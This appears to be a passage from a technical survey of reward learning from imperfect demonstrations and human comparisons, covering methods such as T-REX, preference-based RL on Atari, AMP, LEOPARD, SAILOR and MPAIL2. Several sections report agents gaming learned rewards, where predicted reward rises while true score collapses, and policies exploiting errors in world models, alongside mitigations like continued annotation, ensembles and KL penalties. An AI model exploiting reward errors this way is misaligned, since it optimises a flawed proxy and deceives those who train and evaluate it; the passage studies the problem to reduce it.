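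$$\max_{\rho}\; r\cdot\rho \;-\; r\cdot\rho_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Suppose one driver always takes route A, which is at most 0.05 worse than the best route, and another always takes route B, which is at most 0.2 worse. These limits rule out any reward on which route C beats A by 0.1 or A beats B by 0.3. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Together, the demonstrators' limits can leave only rewards that make the truly optimal behaviour optimal, even if none of them comes close to that behaviour.

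Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which their method's error becomes arbitrarily small, while a maximum entropy method and a ranking method in the style of T-REX stay wrong by a fixed amount. The maximum entropy method fails because it tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often. These constructed cases don't show how often the older methods fail in practice. The new method also needs a source for its limits. A limit that is too strict excludes the true reward, and if all the limits are loose, they exclude very little. A reward that is equal everywhere always satisfies the limits, so the method needs a further preference to rule it out, as Ng and Russell's original method did.

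Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to estimate the quality of the demonstrators from the recordings. They assume that everyone's data mixes the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in different proportions. The bad behaviour can be a shared habit and doesn't have to be random. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each pair of state and action. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, one with 80% good behaviour and the other with 20%. A pair that the classifier attributes to the better demonstrator with probability 0.8 is certainly good, one at 0.2 is certainly bad, and one at 0.5 is equally likely to be either. The algorithm alternates between estimating the proportions and scoring the pairs, then uses the scores as a reward for RL and keeps refining them as the learner practises.

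In simulated control tasks, this worked even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data was good, and the learner did about as well as methods trained on the good part alone. The good behaviour has to be in the data, so the method can beat every demonstrator but doesn't go beyond the best behaviour they showed between them. The demonstrations alone also don't determine which of the two behaviours is good, because swapping the labels fits them equally well. Pan and colleagues need at least one answer from an expert to settle that.

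## Adding human comparisons or a task reward to demonstrations

T-REX collects all its rankings before RL begins, so nobody corrects the learned reward if the agent later finds a way to earn it without playing well. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) started from demonstrations and kept collecting human comparisons of the agent's own play throughout training. Their agents clearly beat an expert game tester at Pong and Enduro without receiving the game score as a reward, but fell short of the tester in six of the other seven games.

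A hand-written task reward can also take a learner beyond its demonstrations. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used motion recordings only to teach simulated characters how to move, while a separate reward defined their task.

### Comparing clips while the agent learns

Ibarz and colleagues took their comparison method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The method trains a neural-network reward on these answers, using the loss that T-REX later adopted. An RL algorithm trains the policy on the current reward, and the next comparisons use clips from the improved policy.

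The predicted probability of each answer includes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so it never exceeds 95%. A single wrong answer then adds at most 3.0 to the loss and can't force a large change in the reward.

Christiano and colleagues nearly matched RL on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks using 700 human comparisons, each of which took a person three to five seconds. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Nobody had demonstrated a backflip or written a reward for one. The person only had to recognise which clip looked more like a backflip.

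Human comparisons have two weaknesses. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that they provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour, and annotators can only compare behavior the agent already produces. If the agent never makes progress in a game, annotators have no clip of progress to prefer.

### Demonstrations first, then 6,800 comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to get past this early stage. For each game, they had three to nine recordings by the game tester. Training went as follows:

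1. The policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. It plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. The reward network trains on these comparisons, and the policy trains on the recordings again, this time with predicted rewards attached.
4. The agent plays 100,000 steps while RL optimises the predicted reward. The annotator compares some of the new clips, and the reward network trains again.

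The fourth step repeats 500 times, and the annotator supplies another 6,300 comparisons at a decreasing rate. All 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours at 750 an hour. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many comparisons. In one variant, a program added 1,000 comparisons at the start by pairing clips of the agent's first attempts with clips from the recordings and marking the recorded clip in each pair as better.

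In most runs the annotator was also a program, which picked the clip that had earned more points. The game score therefore reached the agent indirectly, through comparisons that covered less than 1% of its play. The table gives results for the full number of program-made comparisons, including the extra 1,000. The last column gives scores for DQfD, the RL algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues built on, trained on the true reward.

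| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
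| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues count Pong and Enduro as wins over the demonstrator. Breakout is a marginal third win, because its scores varied a lot depending on whether the agent happened to discover that it could tunnel behind the bricks. Agents trained on the true reward beat the best demonstration in only four of the nine games, so in the other five, even a perfect learned reward would probably not have been enough to outperform the demonstrator with this RL algorithm.

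The demonstrations helped most in games where good play is hard to find by chance. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations led to better play than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, and a single recorded game often gave much of the benefit.

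Replacing the program with human annotators made little difference in most games, but it hurt performance in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes favoured missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game doesn't do, and the agent became passive. The annotators rewarded intermediate steps to help the agent, but it learned to pursue those steps for their own sake.

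### Does the imitation loss hold the agent back?

The agent keeps imitating the recordings during RL. In each recorded state $s$, where the demonstrator took action $a_E$, training adds the loss

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of an action, and the margin $m(a)$ is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 1 for every other. Suppose the agent has correctly worked out that the demonstrator's action is worth 5 and another is worth 5.5. The loss is 1.5, and it pushes the two estimates in the wrong direction until the demonstrator's action leads by 1. That is a large margin, because Ibarz and colleagues scaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of only 0.05 per step.

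Brown and colleagues, who developed T-REX, blame the imitation loss for agents that often play much worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of comparisons. Results on Enduro support this criticism. The agent scored about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with them, and phasing out the imitation loss during training improved the score. But phasing it out made the agent worse at Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Brown and colleagues also point out that the loss requires recordings of the demonstrator's actions.

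The loss therefore hurts when the demonstrator is weak and helps when the agent can't find good play by itself. It doesn't explain scores far below the demonstrator's, since an agent that copied the demonstrator too faithfully would play about as well. Those scores have more to do with how badly pure imitation works in most Atari games and with the limits of the RL algorithm.

T-REX's better record against its demonstrators, seven games out of eight, is also less impressive than the comparison with these results suggests, because its demonstrations were much weaker. Brown and colleagues calculated that the game tester's recordings were on average 38 times better than the ones T-REX had to beat.

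### What happens when the reward is frozen

Ibarz and colleagues next took the reward network from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier than the original training, because the reward was good from the start and didn't keep changing. But the new agent didn't do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the network scored too highly and did more and more of it.

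The original runs had the same weakness, but continued annotation corrected it. Once the agent used an exploit often, the exploit also appeared often in the clips. The annotator marked those clips as worse, and the next update lowered their reward. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen rewards. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley. The poor results with Finn and colleagues' frozen cost function for almond pouring fit the same pattern.

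### Why optimisation finds the mistakes

A learned reward is the true reward plus an error, and RL maximises the sum. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the network's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward of the highest-scoring policy will then overestimate its true reward by about 3.2 on average. RL searches through far more than 1,000 policies, and it moves towards behaviour that is rare in the training data, where errors tend to be larger. It can still find a good policy if the real differences between policies are large compared with the errors. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), exploitation of these errors is especially likely when the reward network is too small or has little data.

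Fresh comparisons reduce the learned reward's errors in the states the agent currently visits. They require an annotator throughout training, and they work only if the annotator can recognise an exploit in a clip shorter than two seconds.

A second remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a trusted starting policy $\pi_0$. For a choice among complete outputs $y$, such as a language model's answers, the usual penalty of strength $\lambda$ makes the best policy

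$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the starting policy gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 times, and the network scores it 3 points above all the others. The trained policy gives that answer 2% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\lambda = 0.3$. The penalty has the same effect on a rare answer that really is 3 points better, so protecting against exploits also limits improvement. *PIRA* (2025) makes this criticism of methods that keep the policy close to the preference data, and it matters especially for a learner that is supposed to outperform its demonstrator.

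One can also train several reward networks and combine their outputs. If their errors are independent, averaging four networks halves the typical error. A more cautious rule uses the lowest score, so that behaviour has to score well on every network. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces hacking when the networks have no systematic bias, but adds that real networks tend to share flawed preferences. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious combinations help substantially, particularly when the labels are noisy, but that some failures are common to every network. Varying the networks' pretraining helps more than varying only the final stage of training. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so extra networks trained on the same data could easily have made the same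 mistake about the area behind the head.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still relies mainly on comparison-based rewards for open-ended language tasks, where no program can check the answer.

### A learned style and a hand-written task

Peng and colleagues avoided asking a learned reward to define the task. They wanted animated characters to move naturally, which is hard to express as a formula, while doing things that are easy to express, such as reaching a location. At each step the character's reward is

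$$r = w^G r^G + w^S r^S,$$

where $r^G$ is a hand-written reward for the task, $r^S$ is a learned reward for style, and both weights were 0.5 in all the task experiments. The style reward comes from a discriminator trained as in GAIL. Motion recordings don't include actions, so it judges pairs of successive poses and speeds instead. It aims to output $D = 1$ for recorded motion and $D = -1$ for the character's, and the style reward is

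$$r^S = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25(D-1)^2\big],$$

which is 1 for motion that passes as recorded, 0.75 for an undecided output of 0, and 0 at −1.

In one task, the character had to walk up to a target and punch it. The 15 recordings showed people either walking or punching, never both, but the character learned to combine the two.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Style reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking naturally but not towards the target | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
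| Lurching to the target and hitting it with a flailing arm | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Walking to the target and punching it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The discriminator compares only moments a thirtieth of a second apart, so it has no information about which movement should follow which. A character that switches from walking to punching loses style reward only during the brief transition, and it learns from the task reward when to switch. The trained character achieved 73% of the maximum task return. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues added recordings of people getting up from the ground. The character learned to recover from falls, and when it fell forwards it tucked into a roll to get up faster, which none of the recordings showed.

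This goes further beyond the demonstrations than avoiding a demonstrator's lapses, but the improvement comes from the task reward, which someone had to write. The recordings also limit performance. In a task with target speeds of 1 to 5 metres per second, characters trained on recordings of walking, jogging and running together achieved 90% of the maximum return. Those trained only on walking achieved 46%, because they never ran.

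When the discriminator was the only source of reward and the recording showed a front flip, the character learned to shuffle forwards without falling instead of flipping. With large collections of recordings, a character may also imitate only a few of the movements, even if others would suit the task better.

The weighted sum is still used for humanoid robots, for example in *DAMP* (2026). *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for walking and running and another for getting up, switching between them based on the robot's state. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains the discriminator on momentum and contact forces instead of poses, using reference motions computed by an optimiser. Its humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger and recovered in about half the time compared with Peng and colleagues'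 method, the strongest alternative tested.

Peng and colleagues had to train a new discriminator for every policy. *FMP* (2026) describes newer methods that train a generative model on the recordings in advance and derive the style reward from it. The model can then stay frozen and be reused for many tasks.

### Several kinds of feedback in one reward

Most researchers who combine demonstrations and comparisons use them one after the other, as Ibarz and colleagues largely did. What the reward learned from the demonstrations may then fade while it trains on comparisons. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, put both into a single loss. Their method, LEOPARD, treats every demonstration as better than everything the agent has done. For a trajectory $\tau$ and the set $B$ of trajectories ranked below it, the model's probability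 of choosing $\tau$ is

$$P = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau'\in B} e^{R(\tau')}}.$$

If a demonstration has a predicted return of 3 and two of the agent's attempts have 1 and 2, the probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. With a single trajectory in $B$, this is the ordinary comparison model, so the same formula also covers human comparisons. It can also include rankings among the demonstrations and deliberately bad demonstrations, which rank below the agent's attempts.

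The table compares LEOPARD with running maximum entropy IRL on the demonstrations and then training on comparisons. The runs with both kinds of feedback used half as much of each.

| Task | LEOPARD, comparisons only | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | LEOPARD, both | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 | 1 |
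| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 | −766 |

LEOPARD beats the two-stage method by a wide margin in every task, but the two-stage method was a weak baseline. Maximum entropy IRL did better with all the demonstrations and no comparisons, scoring 1,780 on Ant and 849 on Cliff Walking, more than LEOPARD scored on those tasks with either mixture in the table. The benefit of mixing is less clear than the benefit of the single loss. Demonstrations alone were best on Lunar Lander and Ant, and the gain from mixing on HalfCheetah is about the size of the statistical error. Programs generated all the feedback from the true reward.

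LEOPARD's loss also makes it harder for the agent to outperform the demonstrator. It ranks the demonstrations above both the agent's past and future behaviour, so if the agent became better than the demonstrations, the loss would still push its reward below theirs. The experiments hardly tested this, because their demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues' automatic comparisons were less restrictive because they involved only the agent's first attempts, but they still hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor.

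Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead give each kind of feedback its own probability model and infer a distribution over rewards that accounts for all of them. Besides demonstrations and comparisons, they include ratings and emergency stops. A stop is informative because a supervisor is more likely to intervene after a series of bad actions. If $\Delta_t$ is how much worse the action at step $t$ was than the best one available, the chance of a stop at step $\tau$ is

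$$h = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t\le\tau}\rho^{\,\tau-t}\Delta_t\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ reflects how strict the supervisor is and $\rho$ how quickly earlier mistakes fade. With both set to 0.5, a robot whose last three actions fell short by 0, 1 and 2 has a 71% chance of being stopped. The stop indicates that something went wrong but not what the robot should have done, which a demonstration can supply. Baur and colleagues report that the combined rewards beat those learned from a single kind of feedback, and that the resulting policies cope better with changes to the environment.

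People supervising a robot often correct it by taking over the controls instead of just stopping it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns each correction into comparisons. It ranks the person's behaviour above the robot behaviour it replaced, and uses the timing of the intervention to compare the robot's actions leading up to it. A correction also works as a short demonstration that starts in a state the robot reached by its own mistake, and ordinary demonstrations rarely include such states.

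## Planning with a learned reward to recover from mistakes

A person can teach a robot to recover from mistakes by taking over the controls, but this requires someone to watch the robot. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, tried to teach recovery without these corrections. Their system, SAILOR, starts from a cloned policy. Before each action, it predicts where the policy's plan would lead, scores the predicted states with a learned reward, and searches for a better plan similar to the original. It beat the cloned policy on all twelve simulated tasks in the study.

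The design is based on the usual explanation for why cloned policies fail, which is that they cannot recover after a mistake. Theorists disagree about when this explanation holds.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action 1% of the time in the states the demonstrator visited. The task has 100 steps, and each bad step costs one point. If the policy got straight back on course after every error, it would lose about 0.01 × 100 = 1 point. But as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a mistake can lead to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, where the learner makes more mistakes. If it never recovers from its first error and loses a point on every step from then on, its expected loss is

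$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big) \approx 37.$$

The same policy would lose about 0.5 points on a ten-step task, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss 70 times as large.

A cloned policy with error rate $e$ can lose on the order of $eT^2$ points over $T$ steps, while a learner that corrects itself loses on the order of $eT$. For $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, $eT^2$ is 100. The loss can't exceed $T$, which is also 100, so the bound allows the policy to lose everything. For example, on a 100-step path along a cliff, a policy might copy the demonstrator perfectly at 99 places but always step off the edge at the first. It would fall in every run, even though its average error in the demonstrator's states is 1%.

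In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the learner acts and the demonstrator provides the right action for each state the learner reaches. This reduces the loss to the order of $eT$ if the learner can recover from a mistake within a few steps, as when a car drifts out of its lane and steers back. If mistakes are irreversible, the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger also needs the demonstrator to be available throughout training.

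Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, showed that a learner can avoid error that grows as $T^2$ without further help from the demonstrator, provided it can practise. If a set of candidate rewards includes the true one, and under every candidate the learner's and demonstrator's average rewards per step differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then their true returns differ by at most $\varepsilon T$. On the cliff, a reward that penalises being at the bottom gives a difference of nearly 1 per step, although the cloning error is only 0.01. To reduce the difference to 0.01, the policy can fall at the first step in only about one run in 100, which lowers its average return by about 1 point.

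GAIL belongs to this family. Swamy and colleagues also proved that the $T^2$ factor is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that only compares actions in the demonstrator's states. The comparison makes reward learning look slightly better than it is, because $e$ and $\varepsilon$ measure different things. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that matching whole runs is the harder problem, so a small $\varepsilon$ is harder to achieve than a small $e$.

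### When a cloned policy does not get worse with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that long tasks are less of a problem for cloning than this analysis suggests. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which adds up $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$ over the demonstrator's actions and is already standard in practice. Over a whole trajectory, this sum measures how improbable the demonstrator's sequence of actions is under the policy. Minimising it therefore controls the probability $\rho$ that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. A run with no departure loses no return, and a run with a departure loses at most $R$, the largest possible return, so the expected loss of return is at most $R\rho$.

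For a deterministic demonstrator, $n$ recorded trajectories and a learner that chooses among $N$ candidate policies, they proved that with probability $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The number of steps doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is at most 8.5% of $R$. If the task pays one point for success at the end, $R$ is 1 however long the task is. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$. The policy that steps off the cliff gives the demonstrator's first action a probability of zero, so a single demonstration rules it out, as long as a better candidate is available.

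The dispute depends largely on that proviso. Foster and colleagues assume that the candidates include the demonstrator's exact policy, a condition called realizability. The older bound takes an error rate as given, whatever its cause. If no candidate can match the demonstrator, some error remains however many trajectories the learner gets. Foster and colleagues confirm that the extra factor of $T$ then returns for the classic form of cloning, if this remaining error is measured per step, as is usual.

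They also need the policy to share its parameters across time steps, as nearly all neural policies do. If the demonstrator acts randomly and every step earns a reward, the learner may again need on the order of $T^2$ trajectories, unless single actions have little effect on the final return. The interactive methods that Foster and colleagues found no better than cloning, such as DAgger, query the demonstrator. They cite other work in which a learner that practises alone, as in IRL, does gain on long tasks.

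Their experiments fit the theory. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, with rewards scaled to keep the total constant, the clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. But in both tasks the demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as the clone, so realizability held by design. In a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex policy, the shortfall grew with length.

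These conditions are doubtful for robot manipulation. In SAILOR's tasks, people demonstrated by steering a robot arm with a hand controller. People don't do exactly the same thing twice, and they may react to things the robot's two cameras don't show. There were also only tens of demonstrations, far fewer than in the example above.

### What SAILOR computes before each action

The base policy is a diffusion policy, which generates a plan by starting from random numbers and removing noise in stages. It is trained on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. It uses the camera images and the arm's position to propose the next eight actions.

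A world model then predicts the results of those actions. It compresses the images into a short list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and predicts how $z$ changes with each action. Predicting $z$ takes much less computation than predicting images, so the planner can simulate hundreds of plans at once.

The reward model is a small network that scores each latent state by how much it resembles the demonstrator's. Training minimises

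$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[r(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[r(z)],$$

plus a penalty that keeps the scores from changing too steeply between similar states. This is a discriminator much like GAIL's, trained with Swamy and colleagues' loss. Here, though, its scores mainly guide a search over predicted futures.

Eight steps are often too few to finish a grasp, so SAILOR also learns a value estimate $V$, the discounted reward it can expect after the plan ends. Five networks estimate it. The planner averages two of them, picked at random, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement among all five, which steers it away from states where the estimate is unreliable. With $k = 8$, the score of a plan is

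$$\hat Q = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h\, r(z_{t+h}) + \gamma^k\, V(z_{t+k}).$$

The planner draws 256 random corrections, adds each one to the base plan, simulates the results and scores them. The best few dozen determine the centre and spread of the next draw. After six rounds, the robot carries out only the first action of the corrected plan, observes its new state, and repeats the search.

Suppose the gripper has come down 2 cm to the left of a can. The base plan is to close the gripper and lift, because that is what the demonstrator did at this point. Ignoring the discount, the scores might look like this:

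| Correction | Reward during the plan | Value at its end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 cm to the right | 1.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 4 cm to the right | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Moving sideways looks less like a demonstration while it is happening, since no demonstrator needed to do it. The planner chooses it because it ends with the gripper around the can, and from there the robot can again act as the demonstrators did.

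### Three phases of training

Training starts from the cloned base policy and a fixed budget of steps in the environment.

1. **Warm start.** The base policy, with a little noise added, uses about 20% of the budget. The world model, reward model and value estimate train on these attempts together with the demonstrations.
2. **Online fine-tuning.** The complete system, planner included, acts for 3,500 steps at a time. After each round, the models train on the enlarged collection. The reward model gets only one update for every hundred that the world model gets, which keeps training stable.
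3. **Distillation.** After every ten rounds, the planner goes back over 64 recent trajectories and works out a corrected action for each observation. The base policy then trains to predict these actions.

The second and third phases alternate until the budget runs out. Distillation is effectively DAgger with the planner replacing the demonstrator. The base policy learns to handle situations that used to need a search, and the next search starts from a better plan.

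Half of the world model's training data comes from the robot's own attempts. A model trained only on demonstrations would have few examples of dropped cans and missed handles, and the robot needs to predict the consequences of such mistakes to recover from them. Jain and colleagues' method requires the model to be accurate only in the states that the demonstrator and the robot reach.

### Twelve simulated tasks

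The tasks come from three benchmarks, Robomimic, RoboSuite and ManiSkill. Jain and colleagues trained on three dataset sizes for each. Half of the tasks give an idea of the range:

| Task | Demonstrations | Practice steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 1, 3 or 5 | 100,000 |
| Lift a block | 5, 10 or 15 | 100,000 |
| Push a cube with a tool | 5, 10 or 15 | 300,000 |
| Put a cereal box in the right bin | 20, 25 or 30 | 500,000 |
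| Fit a square tool into a slot | 50, 75 or 100 | 500,000 |
| Put bread and a can in separate bins | 50, 75 or 100 | 500,000 |

On every task and at every dataset size, SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations. The gaps were especially large when there were few demonstrations. The success rates came from 50 attempts in each of three training runs.

On three of the tasks, Jain and colleagues trained the cloned policy on up to 200 demonstrations, roughly five to ten times as many as SAILOR had. Its performance improved until about 100 demonstrations, then levelled off below SAILOR's. One would expect this if some of the cloned policy's error came from a mismatch with the demonstrator that more data can't remove, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

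However, the comparison counts only demonstrations. SAILOR also practiced for up to 500,000 steps, which is more than 1,600 full-length attempts on one of these tasks, fitting a round tool. In simulation, that much practice is preferable to collecting about 150 more demonstrations, but on a physical robot, someone would have to put the objects back after each attempt.

Jain and colleagues also trained a reward in the same way but used an ordinary RL algorithm to update the diffusion policy directly, without a world model or planner. This version did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much practice. It learned its reward from a separate image encoder, so the two systems differ in more than the planning, but the difference in practice is large enough to suggest that the world model greatly reduces the amount needed.

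In the tasks tested, performance dropped without the warm start, without distillation, or when the world model was not trained on both demonstrations and the robot's own data. Combining the two kinds of data helped from the beginning in the cube-pushing task and raised the final success rate in the cereal task.

Jain and colleagues looked most closely at recovery by rewinding failed runs of the base policy to a point where success was still possible and letting SAILOR take over. The learned reward distinguished the base policy's failure from SAILOR's success, even when the failure was as subtle as narrowly missing a slot after a good grasp. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often SAILOR recovers, but they do show both outcomes from the same situation, which an overall success rate can't.

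### Searching harder, and what the search is for

With enough computation, a search may find plans that score well on a learned reward but fail at the task. Jain and colleagues tested whether this would happen to SAILOR. Success rose as they increased the number of sampled corrections to 256, the number used in training, and didn't fall with eight times as many.

That is reassuring, but the test is not very severe. If errors are independent and normally distributed, going from 256 plans to 2,048 raises the expected overestimate for the top-scoring plan only from about 2.8 to 3.4 standard deviations. The search also starts from a cloned plan, and the reward had been trained against the planner's own behaviour. A new policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward would have much more freedom to find mistakes in it.

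Like GAIL, SAILOR is designed to match the demonstrator's outcomes, and its reward gives low scores to unfamiliar behaviour even when it is better. Jain and colleagues describe their method as competing with the expert instead of looking for the best possible policy. SAILOR outperforms the policy cloned from the demonstrator, but this does not mean it outperforms the demonstrator.

### Practising on real robots

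All of SAILOR's experiments were in simulation. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) combined a planner with a discriminator reward on a real robot to learn navigation from as little as a single demonstration with no recorded actions.

In the follow-up, *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) moved to robot arms and trained a world model, a reward, a value estimate and a policy together on the physical robot. Their system, MPAIL2, receives only what the demonstrator's cameras and sensors recorded, not the actions, so unlike SAILOR, it doesn't start from a cloned policy. The table shows success rates for three tasks, where the cloned policy did have the demonstrator's actions.

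| Task | Cloned policy | MPAIL2 without planner, best version | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 94% | 64% | 100% | 62% |
| Pick and place | 12% | 16% | 82% | 68% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 34% | 4% | 55% | 35% |

Learning to pick and place took less than 40 minutes, including time to reset the objects. An RL algorithm that had both a reward and the demonstrator's actions never succeeded with the same amount of practice.

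The best version is the one saved during training that performed best, and picking it required success rates that the learner never used. A user without those success rates would get the final version, which was far better than cloning at pick-and-place, about equal to it on the mug task, and much worse at pushing. Han and colleagues acknowledge that performance can deteriorate late in adversarial training and that they have no reliable rule for when to stop.

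Their robot also learned a recovery that nobody had demonstrated. In the first few minutes, it behaved like the cloned policy, and after missing a grasp it continued the rest of the motion with an empty gripper. After about ten minutes of practice, it had learned to retry the grasp before moving on. Moving an empty gripper to the target earns little reward because it doesn't look like the demonstrations. This is the most direct support so far for the claim that a robot can learn recovery from a learned reward, since the result came from a physical robot that received no corrections.

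The planner helped most while the reward was still changing. Early in training, acting on the planner's choices succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than acting on the policy's. Once the reward had stabilized, the policy did better. Han and colleagues suggest switching to the policy at that point or making the search more precise.

A planner can exploit errors in the world model as well as errors in the reward. *PlayWorld* (2026) used RL inside a learned video model of the world to improve a robot policy cloned from fewer than ten demonstrations. When the video model was trained only on demonstrations, it sometimes failed to recognise failures. The policy learned to exploit this, and its success on the real robot fell. A model trained on the robot's own unsupervised play gave success rates up to 65% higher, and the policy learned recoveries that weren't in the demonstrations. *VLAW*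 (2026) also describes world models trained mostly on successes as over-optimistic, and adds real attempts, including failures, to the training data. SAILOR guards against the same problem by mixing demonstrations with its own attempts.

Recovery near a familiar path doesn't extend to unfamiliar tasks. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) adapted SAILOR's search to their own world model and replaced its learned reward with the judgement of a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The adapted version succeeded 16% of the time on tasks that joined two familiar ones and 4% of the time with objects in new places. It failed in all 40 attempts at two new tasks with a real arm. In their own planner, the vision-language model proposes where to move and revises the proposal after seeing the predicted result. This planner succeeded 72% of the time on the joined tasks,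 82% with objects in new places and 65% on the real arm.

Because these results were obtained without the learned reward, they provide little evidence about its quality. They suggest a weakness in searching around a policy's plan. When objects move, a cloned policy may keep reaching for the place where the can used to be, and a small correction to that plan still ends in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues' planner could propose a different destination, but it depended on a judge that could recognise success in a task without demonstrations. SAILOR's reward is not that general, because it learns only to distinguish one task's demonstrations from the robot's attempts.

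## Robot reward models that learn from failures as well as successes

Several groups have trained reward models for many tasks, which take a video of a robot and a written instruction such as "stack up the cups" and output a score for the attempt. Training these models requires large collections of recordings, but most robot datasets hold successful demonstrations, because people collected them for behavioural cloning and filtered out the failures. These datasets therefore provide few examples of failure for training a reward model.

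Some researchers have responded by producing failures on purpose, and others by designing rewards that can be learned from successes alone. Both approaches have improved the performance of real robots, although usually over a cloned policy rather than the demonstrator.

### Progress as a reward

A progress model is a simpler way than IRL to learn a reward from the same demonstrations. If a successful demonstration has $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$, and a network learns to predict that label from the images and the instruction. Increases in predicted progress can then serve as the reward for RL. Training the network requires no partition function, no RL and no model of how the demonstrator makes decisions, so it's easy to do for thousands of tasks at once.

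The labels assume that the demonstrator advanced at a constant rate, which is a stronger assumption than the one behind guided cost learning's penalty on rising costs. If a person takes ten seconds to insert a plug and fumbles for three of them, the labels rise by 0.3 during the fumbling. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) instead links similar states from different demonstrations in a graph. It measures progress by changes in distance through the graph rather than by elapsed time, so a fumble can count as no progress or as lost progress.

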